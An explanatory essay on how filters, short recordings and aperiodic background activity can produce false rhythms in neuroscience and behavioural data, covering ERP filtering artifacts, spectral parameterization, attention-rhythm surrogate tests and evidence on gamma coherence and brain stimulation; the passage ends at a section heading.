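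Suppose we average ten random numbers at a time, moving along the list one number at each step. Neighbouring averages share nine of their ten numbers, so their correlation is 0.9. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the original list rises above its mean and falls back about once every 4 steps, and the averaged list does so about once every 14. These waves vary in length, but a filter that passes a narrower band of frequencies makes them regular. After random noise passes through the five-weight filter above ten times, its power at periods 4 and 12 is less than 1% of its power at period 6, and it looks like a sine wave whose height and timing slowly drift. The economic historian Vincent Barnett, whom Hamalainen (2009) quotes, describes the Slutsky effect as a periodicity that approaches that of sine waves.

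Many economists call it the Slutsky–Yule effect, because the British statistician Udny Yule published a related result in the same year. In Yule's model, each value depends on the two before it plus a random push:

x(t) = a·x(t − 1) − b·x(t − 2) + noise.

With suitable constants a and b, this describes something like a pendulum that people keep hitting at random, which really does swing back and forth even though the pushes have no rhythm. Slutsky's result also suggested that the economy might add up random shocks in a way that produces booms and slumps. The same arithmetic can therefore produce a real oscillation in the economy or the brain, or an artifact if the researcher's software performs it.

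Researchers disagree about whether filters create false cycles. Pollock argues in *Spurious Cycles in Macroeconomic Data* that the filters economists commonly use today cannot. They may disagree partly about the word "create". A filter of this kind multiplies the strength of each frequency by a fixed factor, so it can't add power at a frequency where the input had none. Random noise already contains waves of every period, including 6, and the filter makes the period-6 wave visible by removing the others. The mistake is to conclude that period 6 was special in the original data.

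It is hard to argue someone out of this mistake. *Filters* includes among its "horror scenarios" a dispute between two researchers, one of whom finds layer upon layer of oscillations in brain signals. The other suspects ringing but struggles to prove it, because any signal is a sum of waves and each filter does extract a different part of it. They need evidence that the frequency stood out before filtering, which means separating a rhythm from the background activity around it. The same is true when the signal is a language model's activations along a text.

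### Responses that start too early

Neuroscientists often measure how the brain responds to a picture or a word by recording voltages on the scalp and averaging them over many presentations. The average is called an event-related potential. Slow drift from sweat and electrodes can hide this average, so researchers apply a high-pass filter.

A high-pass filter in effect subtracts the slow part of a signal. For example, a signal might be a bump of three 1s with zeros on both sides. Subtracting from each value the average of the nine values centred on it shrinks the bump to 0.67 and creates a dip to −0.33 on each side. The output has three deflections instead of one, although the original signal never went below zero.

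The first dip comes before the bump because the average includes future values, which makes the filter acausal. No physical device could do this in real time, but software can apply an acausal filter to a stored recording, usually by running an ordinary filter forwards and then backwards. Researchers like this method because it doesn't delay the peaks. If the average covered only the current value and the eight before it, the filter would be causal, and the only dip would come after the bump.

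Acunzo, MacKenzie and van Rossum (2012), in *Systematic biases in early ERP and ERF components*, demonstrated how this can produce a false discovery. They showed 24 people neutral, fearful and happy faces and measured the response 50 to 100 milliseconds after each face appeared. Researchers disagree about whether emotion can affect such an early response. Without a high-pass filter, the responses to the three kinds of face did not differ significantly. With an acausal high-pass filter and a cutoff of 0.5 or 1 Hz, they did (p < 0.001).

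The early effect came from a later response that the filter had spread backward in time. Between 400 and 500 milliseconds, happy faces produced a larger positive voltage than neutral faces, partly because participants had to press a button for some of the happy ones. Across participants, the size of this later difference correlated at 0.95 with the filter's change to the early one. When the researchers switched to a causal filter with the same 1 Hz cutoff, the early effect was no longer significant.

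Acunzo and colleagues then checked 185 recent papers. Eighty used cutoffs above the recommended maximum of 0.1 Hz, and 40 of those used 1 Hz or more. Five of 13 studies that had found very early effects of attention used cutoffs above 0.5 Hz. As they say, this doesn't make those findings wrong, because the size of the distortion depends on the shape of the response and the type of filter. Most of the papers didn't state whether their filter was causal.

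In language research, a false deflection can lead researchers to infer the wrong mental process. Words that don't make sense in a sentence usually produce a negative deflection called the N400, while grammatical errors usually produce a later positive one called the P600. Researchers use the two to tell whether a task involves meaning or grammar. In *How inappropriate high-pass filters can produce artifactual effects and incorrect conclusions*, Tanner, Morgan-Short and Luck (2015) had 24 people read sentences with errors of both kinds. Without a high-pass filter, grammatical errors such as "many doctors claims" produced a significant P600 but no significant N400. Filters with cutoffs of 0.3 Hz and above added a false but significant N400. With cutoffs above 0.7 Hz, only the false N400 was significant.

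Some participants had a small N400 to grammatical errors, so the filter might have uncovered a real effect. To check, Tanner and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 16 people who mainly had a P600. Their unfiltered average had no sign of an N400, but a 0.5 Hz filter still produced one. Filtering a simulated signal with only a P600-like bump gave the same result.

Filtering can still be better than leaving the data unfiltered. In simulated experiments that drew participants at random from the 24, a cutoff of 0.1 Hz gave the best chance of detecting the true P600 and the lowest chance of a false N400. *EEG is better left alone* (2023) reports larger benefits. In three datasets, high-pass filtering raised the percentage of channels with a significant effect by 13%, 47% and 57%, and the best cutoffs were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.75 Hz. But this measure can't distinguish real effects that the filter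 uncovered from false ones that it created, and the false effects in the face and sentence experiments were also significant.

Time–frequency analysis, which measures the strength and phase of each frequency over time, has the same problem because it is a set of filters. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the phase of a 10 Hz rhythm 200 milliseconds before a flash predicts whether a person will see it. A common analysis uses a window of, say, seven cycles, or 700 milliseconds. Centred 200 milliseconds before the flash, the window extends 150 milliseconds past it and may include the brain's response. The estimated phase could then predict the response because it was calculated partly from that response.

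### A slope from a short recording

A finite recording acts on the spectrum even without a filter. If the voltage drifts steadily upwards, the two ends of the recording don't match, which causes leakage. For a straight line that rises by 1 over N points, the power at frequency k is

|X(k)|² = 1/(4·sin²(πk/N)) ≈ (N/(2πk))² for small k.

Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power to about a quarter. The drift spreads across the whole spectrum as a smooth slope, in this case 1/f². A slow wave that completes only part of a cycle during the recording can also spread this way if its values at the two ends differ.

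Lainscsek and colleagues described this artifact in 2017. It can affect how a researcher judges a peak without creating one, because brain recordings also have an aperiodic background whose power falls with frequency. Subtracting the best-fitting line removes a straight drift, but real drift is rarely perfectly straight.

### A test with reversed pulses

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in structures a few millimetres across and send electrical pulses through them, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. The same electrodes can record how nearby neurons respond, which may help surgeons find the best position. *On the neural basis of deep brain stimulation evoked resonant activity* (Sinclair, Fallon and colleagues, 2019) describes this response as a fading oscillation that lasts tens of milliseconds, but a ringing filter would produce much the same shape.

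A regular train of 130 pulses per second is a sum of harmonics, which are waves at 130, 260, 390 Hz and so on. These waves cancel between pulses. If a notch filter removes the 260 Hz wave, the others no longer cancel completely, and an upside-down copy of the missing wave appears in the gaps. Zivkovic, Sumarac and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating filter-induced oscillations from physiological stimulation-evoked potentials in intracranial recordings*, traced false responses to this mechanism by filtering harmonics out of an artificial pulse train. They also recorded from 18 patients during surgery. They used white matter (nerve-fibre tracts) as a comparison with no real response, and deliberately produced the oscillation in those recordings with a notch filter.

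They distinguish filter artifacts from genuine neural responses by reversing the pulses. Each pulse has a negative and a positive phase, and either can come first. Inverting the input of a linear filter inverts its output, so a filter artifact must reverse. Neurons should respond in much the same way to both versions. In the patients, the filter-induced oscillations reversed and the genuine responses did not.

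Sinclair and colleagues had already used reversed pulses in 14 brain nuclei of seven patients to rule out electrical artifacts. Reversing the pulses reversed the electrical artifact but not the fading oscillation, whose peak heights under the two polarities had a correlation of 0.945. They had also deliberately avoided sharp filters. Electrodes in salt water, where there are no neurons, recorded nothing measurable beyond the first millisecond after a pulse. These results are strong evidence that the neural response is real, though Zivkovic and colleagues show that careless filtering can produce a signal that looks like it.

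The test works only when the researcher can reverse the input without changing what the neurons do. No equivalent reversal exists for a spoken word or for a rhythm in a resting brain.

### What can researchers do about it?

*Filters* first recommends reporting the filter completely: its type, its order (which affects how steep the cutoff is), its cutoff frequencies and whether it ran in one direction or both. The cutoff alone isn't enough, because filters with the same cutoff can ring very differently. A plot of the impulse or step response lets readers judge which ripples the filter could have added.

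Researchers can often avoid the filter. Subtracting the mean removes a constant offset, and fitting a smooth curve and subtracting it removes slow drift. A separate sensor can record power-line hum so that software can subtract it. A plain average over one cycle of the hum (20 milliseconds at 50 Hz) also cancels the hum and all its harmonics. This average has no negative weights, so it cannot ring, but it blurs anything faster than the hum.

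These alternatives have their own problems. A sudden glitch can distort the fitted curve, and some of the methods need several recording channels. A moving average that cannot ring can still turn random noise into waves, as Slutsky's did, and its step response is a smooth ramp that doesn't reveal this effect. A simulation is more informative. De Cheveigné and Nelken suggest filtering a known signal and realistic noise separately. Because the filter is linear, the two outputs add up to the output for the combined input, so they show how the filter changes each part.

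The most direct way to check whether a filter created an effect is to repeat the analysis without the filter, but the effect may then disappear because the noise is back. "Unfiltered" data have also usually been through some filters. *Implicit learning of predictable sound sequences modulates human brain responses* repeated its analysis on data it called unfiltered, because a two-way low-pass filter might have produced the early effects. Those data had still passed through the recording system's band of 0.016 to 150 Hz and three filters that each removed a narrow range of frequencies.

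Repeating the experiment won't show that the filter created the ripples if the second laboratory uses the same filter. That laboratory will get the same ripples at the same times, and the agreement will make the ripples look more like a property of the brain.

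## How do neuroscientists tell a rhythm from background activity?

A power spectrum has a value at 10 Hz for any brain recording, even if no part of the brain was oscillating at that rate. All recordings contain an aperiodic background, which is non-rhythmic activity whose power falls smoothly with frequency, roughly as 1/f^χ. The exponent χ sets how steeply the power falls, and at χ = 0 the power is the same at every frequency, as in white noise. *Methodological considerations for studying neural oscillations* (Donoghue, Schaworonkow and Voytek, 2022) puts the usual range of χ for brain recordings between 0 and 4. Filtering this background to the alpha band (8–12 Hz) produces a wave that looks like a real rhythm, as it does with other random noise.

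Their paper sets out seven checks for studying brain rhythms. The first is to confirm that a rhythm is present by finding a peak that rises above the background in the spectrum. Researchers should look for this peak in each participant, because a group average can have a clear peak even when some participants have none.

### Fitting the background

To measure how far a peak rises, one has to estimate the background beneath it. Donoghue, Haller and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterizing neural power spectra into periodic and aperiodic components*, introduced a program that describes the logarithm of the power as a falling background plus a set of bell-shaped peaks:

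P(f) = b − χ·log₁₀(f) + Σ aₙ·exp(−(f − cₙ)²/(2wₙ²)).

Here b sets the overall level, and the nth peak has height aₙ, centre cₙ and width wₙ. The background is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The program fits the background first and then adds peaks one at a time.

Suppose b = 2 and χ = 1, with one peak of height 0.5 at 10 Hz. The background power at 10 Hz is 10, and the peak raises the total to about 32. If χ increases to 1.5 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 10. Someone who measured only the power at 10 Hz would report that the alpha rhythm had lost two-thirds of its power.

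Comparing power in two frequency bands doesn't separate a rhythm from the background. Researchers have proposed the ratio of theta power (4–8 Hz) to beta power (13–30 Hz) as a marker of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). With no rhythm at all and background power falling as 1/f^χ, the ratio of power at 6 Hz to power at 20 Hz is (20/6)^χ, which is 3.3 for χ = 1 and 6.1 for χ = 1.5. *Electrophysiological Frequency Band Ratio Measures Conflate Periodic and Aperiodic Neural Activity* criticizes band ratios in general on these grounds. Donoghue, Schaworonkow and Voytek cite one ADHD study that traced the difference in ratios to the background and another that traced part of it to an alpha peak slow enough to fall in the theta band.

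A steeper background can also make a rhythm seem slower. To follow a rhythm's frequency over time, researchers often filter the signal to a band around it and measure how fast the phase advances. Because the background is stronger at the low end of that band, it lowers the estimate. Samaha and Cohen (2021), in *Power spectrum slope confounds estimation of instantaneous oscillatory frequency*, found in simulations that the error grew as the background got steeper.

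### Problems with the fit

The fitted peaks depend on the assumed shape of the background. For example, a background with power 1/(100 + f²) is nearly flat at low frequencies and bends downwards around 10 Hz. A straight line through its values at 1 and 40 Hz, on logarithmic axes, underestimates the power at 10 Hz by a factor of 2.9, so the program could report a broad peak where there is no rhythm. The program has a setting for backgrounds with a bend, but the researcher must decide whether to use it. *Excitation/Inhibition balance relates to cognitive function and gene expression in temporal lobe epilepsy* checked its spectra for bends, found none and used the straight line.

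Large peaks cause the opposite problem by pulling the line upwards. *Evaluating and Comparing Measures of Aperiodic Neural Activity* describes a simpler remedy, which is to leave out the frequencies that usually contain rhythms and fit a line to the rest.

The fitted height of a peak can also change when only the background has changed. The formula adds logarithms, so a height of 0.5 means that the total power is 3.2 times the background. But if the rhythm and the background come from separate sources, their powers add. In the earlier example, the rhythm would then contribute about 22 of the total of 32. If the background at 10 Hz fell from 10 to 3.2 while the rhythm stayed the same, the total would be 25 and the fitted height would rise from 0.5 to 0.89, which would look like a stronger rhythm.

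Another method, irregular-resampling auto-spectral analysis (IRASA), subtracts the background from the power itself rather than from its logarithm. *Distinct and complementary mechanisms of oscillatory and aperiodic alpha activity in visuospatial attention* explains the procedure. IRASA stretches and compresses the recording by matching factors, such as 1.1 and 1/1.1. This moves a 10 Hz peak to about 9 Hz in one copy and 11 Hz in the other. A 1/f^χ background keeps its slope, but its power is multiplied by some factor in one copy and divided by the same factor in the other. Multiplying the two spectra and taking the square root therefore restores the background and weakens the displaced peaks. Repeating this with many factors and taking the median removes most of what is left of the peaks.

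The shape of the background is also a problem for IRASA, because resampling shifts a bend in the background as well as a rhythm's peak. *Separating Neural Oscillations from Aperiodic 1/f Activity* (Gerster, Waterstraat and colleagues, 2022) discusses the challenges of this separation and gives recommendations.

Neuroscientists can also measure a signal's regularity instead of its power. Lagged coherence, for example, measures how well the signal's phase at one moment predicts its phase a few cycles later. *Universal rhythmic architecture uncovers two modes of neural dynamics* (2026) uses this kind of measure and reports a consistent pattern of rhythmicity across frequencies in recordings from 848 people and 11 rats.

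### When the peak changes but the rhythm doesn't

Even a genuine peak can grow or shrink without the rhythm getting stronger or weaker. Many brain rhythms come in short bursts. If the bursts fill 40% of a recording instead of 20%, the average power of the rhythm doubles, though each burst is as strong as before. Averaging over trials hides the bursts, because brief bursts at different times add up to what looks like one long oscillation. Donoghue and colleagues therefore recommend looking at single trials and measuring the number, length and strength of the bursts separately.

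Each electrode on the scalp also picks up several sources at once. Two alpha rhythms of equal strength that are half a cycle apart cancel at an electrode midway between them. If they later synchronize, a peak appears in that electrode's spectrum even though neither source has become stronger. Researchers use source-separation methods to try to undo this mixing, but the results depend on the assumptions they choose.

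The phase of a weak rhythm is hard to measure accurately. Donoghue and colleagues simulated pairs of oscillations that always had the same phase, then reduced the power of one. The measured agreement between their phases fell because noise increasingly determined the estimated phase of the weaker one. In a real experiment, this drop could be mistaken for two brain regions becoming less synchronised.

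### Sharp edges and false coupling

Brain rhythms often differ in shape from a sine wave. The mu rhythm over the sensorimotor cortex is arch-shaped, and the theta rhythm in the hippocampus resembles a sawtooth. The spectra of such waves have harmonics, so a 10 Hz mu rhythm can produce a second peak at 20 Hz, in the beta band, which a researcher might mistake for a separate beta rhythm.

The harmonics can also create false phase–amplitude coupling. In real coupling, the strength of a fast rhythm varies with the phase of a slow one, and some neuroscientists think the brain uses this to coordinate activity at different speeds. Researchers look for it by filtering the recording into a slow and a fast band, then testing whether the fast band's strength depends on the slow band's phase.

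Let θ be the phase of a 10 Hz rhythm with harmonics at 20 and 30 Hz. A filter that passes both harmonics at equal strength gives

cos 2θ + cos 3θ = 2·cos(θ/2)·cos(5θ/2).

The last factor is a fast wave at 25 Hz. Its strength, 2·|cos(θ/2)|, is greatest at θ = 0 and zero at θ = 180°, so it rises and falls once per 10 Hz cycle. The test for coupling would be positive even though there is only one rhythm. Each cycle of the waveform has a sharp edge, which contains the fast activity.

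A single harmonic has constant strength, so the apparent coupling arises only if the filter also lets through at least part of a neighbouring harmonic, as real filters usually do. In Donoghue and colleagues' simulation, a 15–25 Hz filter was enough to produce apparent coupling from a non-sinusoidal 10 Hz rhythm.

When coupling between a slow rhythm and faster activity appears only in narrow bands at exact multiples of the slow frequency, it probably comes from the shape of the slow wave. Scott Cole and Bradley Voytek developed measures of individual cycles, such as how long the signal takes to rise and fall and how sharp its peaks are. If these measures change between two conditions along with the coupling, the waveform may explain the change in coupling. Real coupling and sharp waveforms can occur together, though, so an asymmetrical wave doesn't rule coupling out. Juhan Aru and colleagues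 warned in 2015 that a change in a rhythm's power can also alter the measured coupling, by making the rhythm's phase easier or harder to estimate.

### Does attention have a rhythm?

Since 2012, many psychologists have reported that attention switches between objects about three to eight times per second. The typical experiment needs no brain recording. A participant watches two objects, and a flash draws attention to one of them. The flash supposedly also resets the brain's rhythms, so that they line up across trials. After a delay that varies from trial to trial, a faint target appears on one of the objects. The researchers plot the share of targets detected at each delay, compute the spectrum of this curve and look for a peak.

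In one of the first studies, Ayelet Landau and Pascal Fries analyzed a curve that covered 0.85 seconds at 60 points per second, long enough for only 3.4 cycles of a 4 Hz rhythm. To test whether a peak in the spectrum was significant, they shuffled the delays among the trials many times and recomputed the spectrum each time.

In *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure*, Brookshire (2022) argued that shuffled data are the wrong comparison because shuffling removes every pattern in time, not only rhythms. For example, accuracy 300 milliseconds after the flash is more similar to accuracy at 333 milliseconds than to accuracy at one second. Accuracy may also dip once after the flash and recover.

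The simplest model of the first kind of pattern is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. If the fraction is one half and there are 60 values per second, the expected power at 4 Hz is 2.2 times that of the shuffled data, even though nothing in the process repeats. Researchers usually also subtract a straight-line trend before computing the spectrum, which reduces the power at the lowest frequencies and makes the remaining slope look like a peak.

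Brookshire simulated 1,000 experiments for each of four kinds of accuracy curve, none of them rhythmic. A valid test for rhythm should give a false positive in at most 5% of these experiments.

| Simulated accuracy over time | Shuffling, as in Landau and Fries | Shuffling, as in a 2013 study by Fiebelkorn and colleagues | AR surrogate | Robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0% |
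| White noise | 21.9% | 47.0% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| AR(1) | 22.6% | 73.8% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Random walk | 46.0% | 83.5% | 4.4% | 1.5% |

The last two columns show Brookshire's alternatives. The AR surrogate method fits an AR(1) process to the real curve, generates many artificial curves from that process and compares their spectra with the real curve's spectrum. The robust estimate, which comes from climate science, smooths away narrow peaks in the spectrum and fits an AR(1) background to the result.

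Brookshire then reanalysed four published datasets. The original studies had found significant rhythms in 11 of 23 tests, and neither new method found any. However, in simulations with a true rhythm added to a random walk, these methods missed most rhythms that were below 4 Hz or made accuracy vary by less than 20 percentage points. Accuracy typically varies by 15 to 20 points in the reported effects, so the 11 results could have disappeared even if the rhythms were real.

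Re, Tosato, Fries and Landau replied in *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually* (2022) that Brookshire had generated one random curve per experiment and used it for every trial and participant. An AR(1) process has no peaks on average, but any single run has some by chance. Repeating that run in every trial turns a chance peak into a real pattern that follows each flash, so detecting it is not a false positive. When they generated a new curve for each trial, or even just for each participant, the false positive rate fell to near 5%.

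They also found an error in how the AR surrogate method scaled its artificial data. Correcting it raised the false-positive rate to about 8%. When the data contained a true 4 Hz rhythm with swings of 10 to 30 points, both of Brookshire's methods detected it less than half the time.

The criticism of sensitivity is convincing, but the new simulations don't justify shuffling. If every trial has its own random curve, the curves cancel in the average and leave accuracy nearly constant over time. Everyone already agreed that shuffling works in that case. The dispute is about non-rhythmic patterns that occur after every flash, and psychologists know of some. People often miss a second target that appears 100 to 500 milliseconds after a first, and attention is slow to return to a place it has just left. Re and colleagues accept that a significant result shows only a consistent pattern after the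 flash, and that inferring a rhythm requires looking at the shape of the whole spectrum. Brookshire's frozen random walks are not realistic models of such patterns either, so we can't use the percentages in the table to estimate how many published rhythms are false.

### Testing each participant separately

Brookshire's AR surrogate method analyses the average curve, so adding participants does little to increase its sensitivity. Harris and Beale, in *Detecting behavioural oscillations with increased sensitivity*, instead fit an AR(1) process to each person's curve and use it to generate artificial data. They subtract the average spectrum of these data from the person's own spectrum, then test whether the remainder is positive across the group. In their simulations, this method detected much weaker rhythms with few false positives. It found significant rhythms in 5 of 20 tests on three of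 Brookshire's four datasets, at frequencies from 3.8 to 11 Hz.

A reviewer of the paper pointed out that the simulated participants all had unrelated background curves. Real participants probably share some non-rhythmic responses to the flash, so the method could still produce false positives that the simulations would not reveal. The reviewer suggested simulating a shared curve to test for this.

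*Robust evidence for theta-band rhythmicity in behavior across two dense-sampling datasets* (Xu, Badaya and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to an older experiment with 34 people and a new one with 26. Participants judged the tilt of a pattern after a cue told them which pattern to judge and which hand to use. After correction for multiple tests, rhythms in accuracy between 3.75 and 7.5 Hz were significant in two of four conditions in the older data and only one of three in the new data. A slower rhythm for harder rules also appeared in the older data but not in the new data.

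"Robust" overstates these results. Each curve had only 11 points across half a second, so a 3.75 Hz wave completed less than two cycles. Several neighbouring frequencies were significant, but on such a short curve they are largely the same measurement. The reviewer's objection to Harris and Beale's method also applies here.

Results from hearing are no more consistent. *Mixed evidence for the rhythmicity of auditory perceptual judgements in humans* (2025) describes three experiments. The first found a rhythm near 2 Hz in the sensitivity of the right ear, the second found one near 6.5 Hz in response bias for the left ear, and the third found one near 3 Hz in sensitivity for both ears combined. If a single rhythm governed these judgements, we would expect its frequency to vary less between experiments.

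Some researchers now think that attention has both rhythmic and aperiodic structure. *Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales* (2025) reports, from five experiments, that aperiodic patterns also shape attention and change with task demands. Studies that relate perception to the phase of brain recordings provide separate evidence for rhythms. Brookshire notes that these studies don't rely on shuffling in time, so the criticism of that method doesn't apply to them.

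### What should surrogate data keep?

The dispute is mainly about which surrogate data to use. Surrogate data should keep every property of the real data except the effect being tested, because any other missing property could also produce a significant difference. Shuffling is a weak test for phantom oscillations in PCA because it removes other properties too.

| Surrogate data | What they keep | What a significant difference shows |
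|---|---|---|
| Values in shuffled order | The values | Some pattern in time |
| Curves from a fitted AR(1) process | The similarity of neighbouring values | More power at a frequency than this similarity explains |
| The same waves with random phases | The whole power spectrum | Some relation between the phases of different waves |

Surrogate data can also keep too much of the original's structure. Randomizing the phases preserves the spectral peaks, so the resulting data can't be used to test for a rhythm. An autoregressive process with two coefficients carries a similar risk because it can oscillate, as Yule's model of a randomly struck pendulum does. If a researcher fitted such a model to rhythmic data, the surrogates could contain the rhythm too, and the test might miss it.

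In a test for phase–amplitude coupling, randomizing the signal's phases destroys both the coupling between two rhythms and the sharp edges of a single rhythm, so either could produce a significant result. A fairer comparison would be a simulated rhythm with the same waveform and no second rhythm.

None of the surrogates in the table preserves a one-off response to the flash. One could fit a smooth curve to people's accuracy and simulate trials from it, but with only three or four cycles of data, it is hard to say which curves count as non-rhythmic. A dip, a recovery and another dip might be two separate responses or the start of an oscillation. Brookshire recommends measuring accuracy for longer, because a sustained rhythm would continue and a brief response would end.

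## If a brain rhythm is real, does it do any work?

When an animal looks at a high-contrast pattern, neurons in its visual cortex often fire in rhythm at 30 to 90 Hz, the gamma band. This rhythm can produce a clear peak above the background in the power spectrum, yet neuroscientists disagree about whether it does anything. Some think gamma helps direct signals from one brain area to another. Others think it is a by-product of the wiring between neurons and the strength of their input.

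### Two explanations of gamma

Gamma rhythms arise when excitatory neurons activate inhibitory neurons, which then silence the excitatory ones for a few milliseconds. When the inhibition wears off, the cycle starts again. In *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015), Pascal Fries argues that this cycle opens brief windows in which neurons respond to input. At 50 Hz a cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond delay could move a signal from the best moment to the worst. If the rhythms of two areas keep a steady phase relation, signals from one can arrive during the other's windows on every cycle. Fries calls this idea communication through coherence.

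Coherence measures how consistent the phase difference between two signals is across trials. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* explains it by drawing the phase difference in each trial as an arrow. If the difference is 90° in all four trials, the arrows line up and their average has length 1. If the differences are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the arrows cancel and the average is 0. The full measure also accounts for the strength of the two signals in each trial.

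The best evidence for Fries's idea comes from experiments on attention. *Cortical layers, rhythms and BOLD signals* describes one in which monkeys attended to one of two stimuli. The stimuli activated separate groups of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but overlapping groups in a later area, V4. Gamma in V4 was synchronised mainly with the V1 neurons that responded to the attended stimulus, and this synchrony switched to the other V1 group when the monkeys switched their attention. We would expect this if gamma selects the signal, but also if attention strengthens the signal in some other way and the synchrony is a result.

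Ray and Maunsell, in *Differences in gamma frequencies across visual cortex restrict their possible use* (2010), found a problem for the idea in awake macaques. Gamma frequency rose with stimulus contrast, and when contrast varied across a large stimulus, neurons only 0.4 millimetres apart had different gamma frequencies. Rhythms of 45 and 50 Hz, for example, drift through every phase relation five times a second unless something synchronises them.

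*A quantitative theory of gamma synchronization in macaque V1* examined how strongly gamma rhythms at different sites synchronise. The researchers recorded from sites 1 to 6 millimetres apart in two macaques, with contrast differences of up to about 43%. They treat frequency differences as part of what regulates synchronisation, since two rhythms can influence each other without settling on one frequency. This weakens Ray and Maunsell's objection, but it doesn't show that the brain uses the synchrony to route signals.

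The effects of attention on gamma are also inconsistent. Fries writes that attended stimuli produce stronger gamma, but Chalk, Herrero and colleagues found weaker gamma in macaque V1 when the animals attended to the stimulus (*Attention Reduces Stimulus-Driven Gamma Frequency Oscillations and Spike Field Coherence in V1*, 2010). They suggest that attention reduced inhibition from surrounding neurons and weakened gamma as a by-product. Ray, Ni and Maunsell studied normalization, in which the activity of a neuron's neighbours scales down its response (*Strength of Gamma Rhythm Depends on Normalization*, 2013). Attention tasks that increased normalization strengthened gamma even when they lowered firing rates.

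### Coherence as a result of communication

The Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* describes a 2021 study in which Marius Schneider, Martin Vinck and colleagues argue that communication between brain areas produces coherence, rather than the reverse. When neurons in one area fire, they cause voltage changes at synapses both in that area and in the areas they project to. Electrodes in both places therefore pick up versions of the same signal, and this alone makes the recordings coherent.

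A simple model shows how. Let the sender's signal be x, and let the receiver's signal be

y = w·x + n,

where w is the strength of the connection and n is unrelated activity in the receiver. If P_x and P_n are the powers of x and n at some frequency, the squared coherence at that frequency is

w²·P_x / (w²·P_x + P_n).

Suppose the connection weight w is 0.3 and the receiver's own power P_n is 1 at every frequency. Squared coherence is 0.09/1.09, or 0.08, at frequencies where the sender's power is 1, and 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, at a gamma peak where the sender's power is 10. Coherence therefore peaks in the gamma band even though the connection treats all frequencies alike and the receiver has no rhythm of its own.

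Schneider and colleagues found that changes in the power of oscillations explained prominent changes in coherence between frontal and parietal cortex, and between V1 and the part of the thalamus that sends it input. *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts* (Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck, 2023) found in simulations that the frequency of the sending area's rhythm also largely determined how much coherence changed. Since attention shifts the gamma frequency in V1, it could change coherence between V1 and V4 even if coherence plays no part in selection.

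*Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (Besosa, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends the by-product view to the hippocampus. They report that the strength of hippocampal gamma rises and falls with the slower theta rhythm, and that gamma's properties shift gradually rather than jumping between separate bands. They argue that if wiring and input strength set a rhythm's frequency, the brain can't use that frequency as an independently adjustable channel.

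This is a good argument against separate channels, but it doesn't show that the rhythm has no effects. A by-product of the wiring can still influence which signals get through. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* presents a circuit model in which one mechanism produces both coherence and communication, and communication is strongest at the frequencies where coherence peaks.

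### Driving neurons with light

To test whether a rhythm has effects, researchers have to intervene. In optogenetics, they give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive channel, so that light makes the neurons more likely to fire. In *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input*, Lewis, Ni and colleagues (2021) did this with excitatory neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Constant blue light, which has no rhythm, produced a gamma peak around 70 Hz, while the yellow control light did not.

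They then made the light flicker at random, with equal power at every frequency up to 500 Hz. Random flicker has no rhythm, and its past brightness doesn't predict its future brightness, so any link between earlier light and later spikes must come from the light's effect on the neurons. Across 13 recording sites in three cats, the gamma-band part of the flicker predicted spikes best. At one site, the average light before a spike rose and fell at about 75 Hz. The light-sensitive channel can't easily explain why gamma predicted best, because in cultured neurons the channel's response peaks at 3 Hz and drops to half its peak by about 40 Hz.

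The circuit therefore acts as a filter that favours gamma, which affects which inputs produce spikes. This is the most direct evidence here that the resonance behind gamma has some function. But the experiment measured only the path from light to spikes at one place in an anaesthetised brain, and did not test whether a rhythm in one area selects among competing signals from another.

Other experiments have measured behaviour. In one reviewed in *For things needing your attention* (2015), researchers imposed a gamma rhythm by stimulating inhibitory neurons with light, and this improved the detection of hard-to-perceive stimuli.

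*Noradrenergic infraslow rhythm during sleep is the critical link between heart-rate dynamics* (2026) altered a natural rhythm in sleeping mice instead of imposing one. Noradrenaline, a signalling chemical, rises and falls slowly during sleep. Whenever its level fell below a chosen threshold, the researchers applied two seconds of stimulation to the brain region that releases it. Raising the threshold triggered the next release sooner, which sped up the rhythm. Stimulation raised the heart rate. But a higher threshold probably keeps the average noradrenaline level higher too, so the effect may not depend on the rhythm's speed.

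### Current through the scalp

In people, researchers more often use transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS), which passes a weak alternating current through the scalp. The current also stimulates nerves in the skin, which could carry its rhythm to the brain. *tACS motor system effects can be caused by transcutaneous stimulation* (2019) proposed this explanation for effects on the motor system. In its animal experiments, current that bypassed the skin did entrain neurons, meaning their spikes tended to fall at a particular phase of the current. But even a current of 0.1 milliamperes produced a field of about 0.9 volts per metre in the brain.

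Fields in human experiments are usually weaker. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations* (2021) kept the field in ferrets below about 0.5 volts per metre to match them and still found entrainment, mainly in fast-spiking neurons. *tACS entrains neural activity while somatosensory input is blocked* (2020) numbed the skin of two monkeys with a local anaesthetic, and the current still entrained neurons. The same laboratory had measured an average field of only 0.19 volts per metre in the monkey hippocampus.

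In 2025, *Neuronal effects of epicranial current stimulation in macaque cortex* reported tests at 10 and 40 Hz. At both frequencies, entrainment increased with field strength when the current was widely spread, but not when it was focused and produced weaker fields at the recording sites. These results show that weak currents can affect neurons directly, but an effect on a person's behaviour might still come from stimulation of the skin.

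Yoon and Hong (2026), in *Gamma frequency transcranial alternating current stimulation over the visual cortex*, randomly assigned people to receive 40 Hz (gamma) stimulation, 7 Hz stimulation or a sham treatment while searching for a contour made of four line segments among distractors. They report that gamma stimulation affected performance. The 7 Hz group controls for the general experience of being stimulated, though the two frequencies may not feel the same.

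### Why an imposed rhythm can mislead

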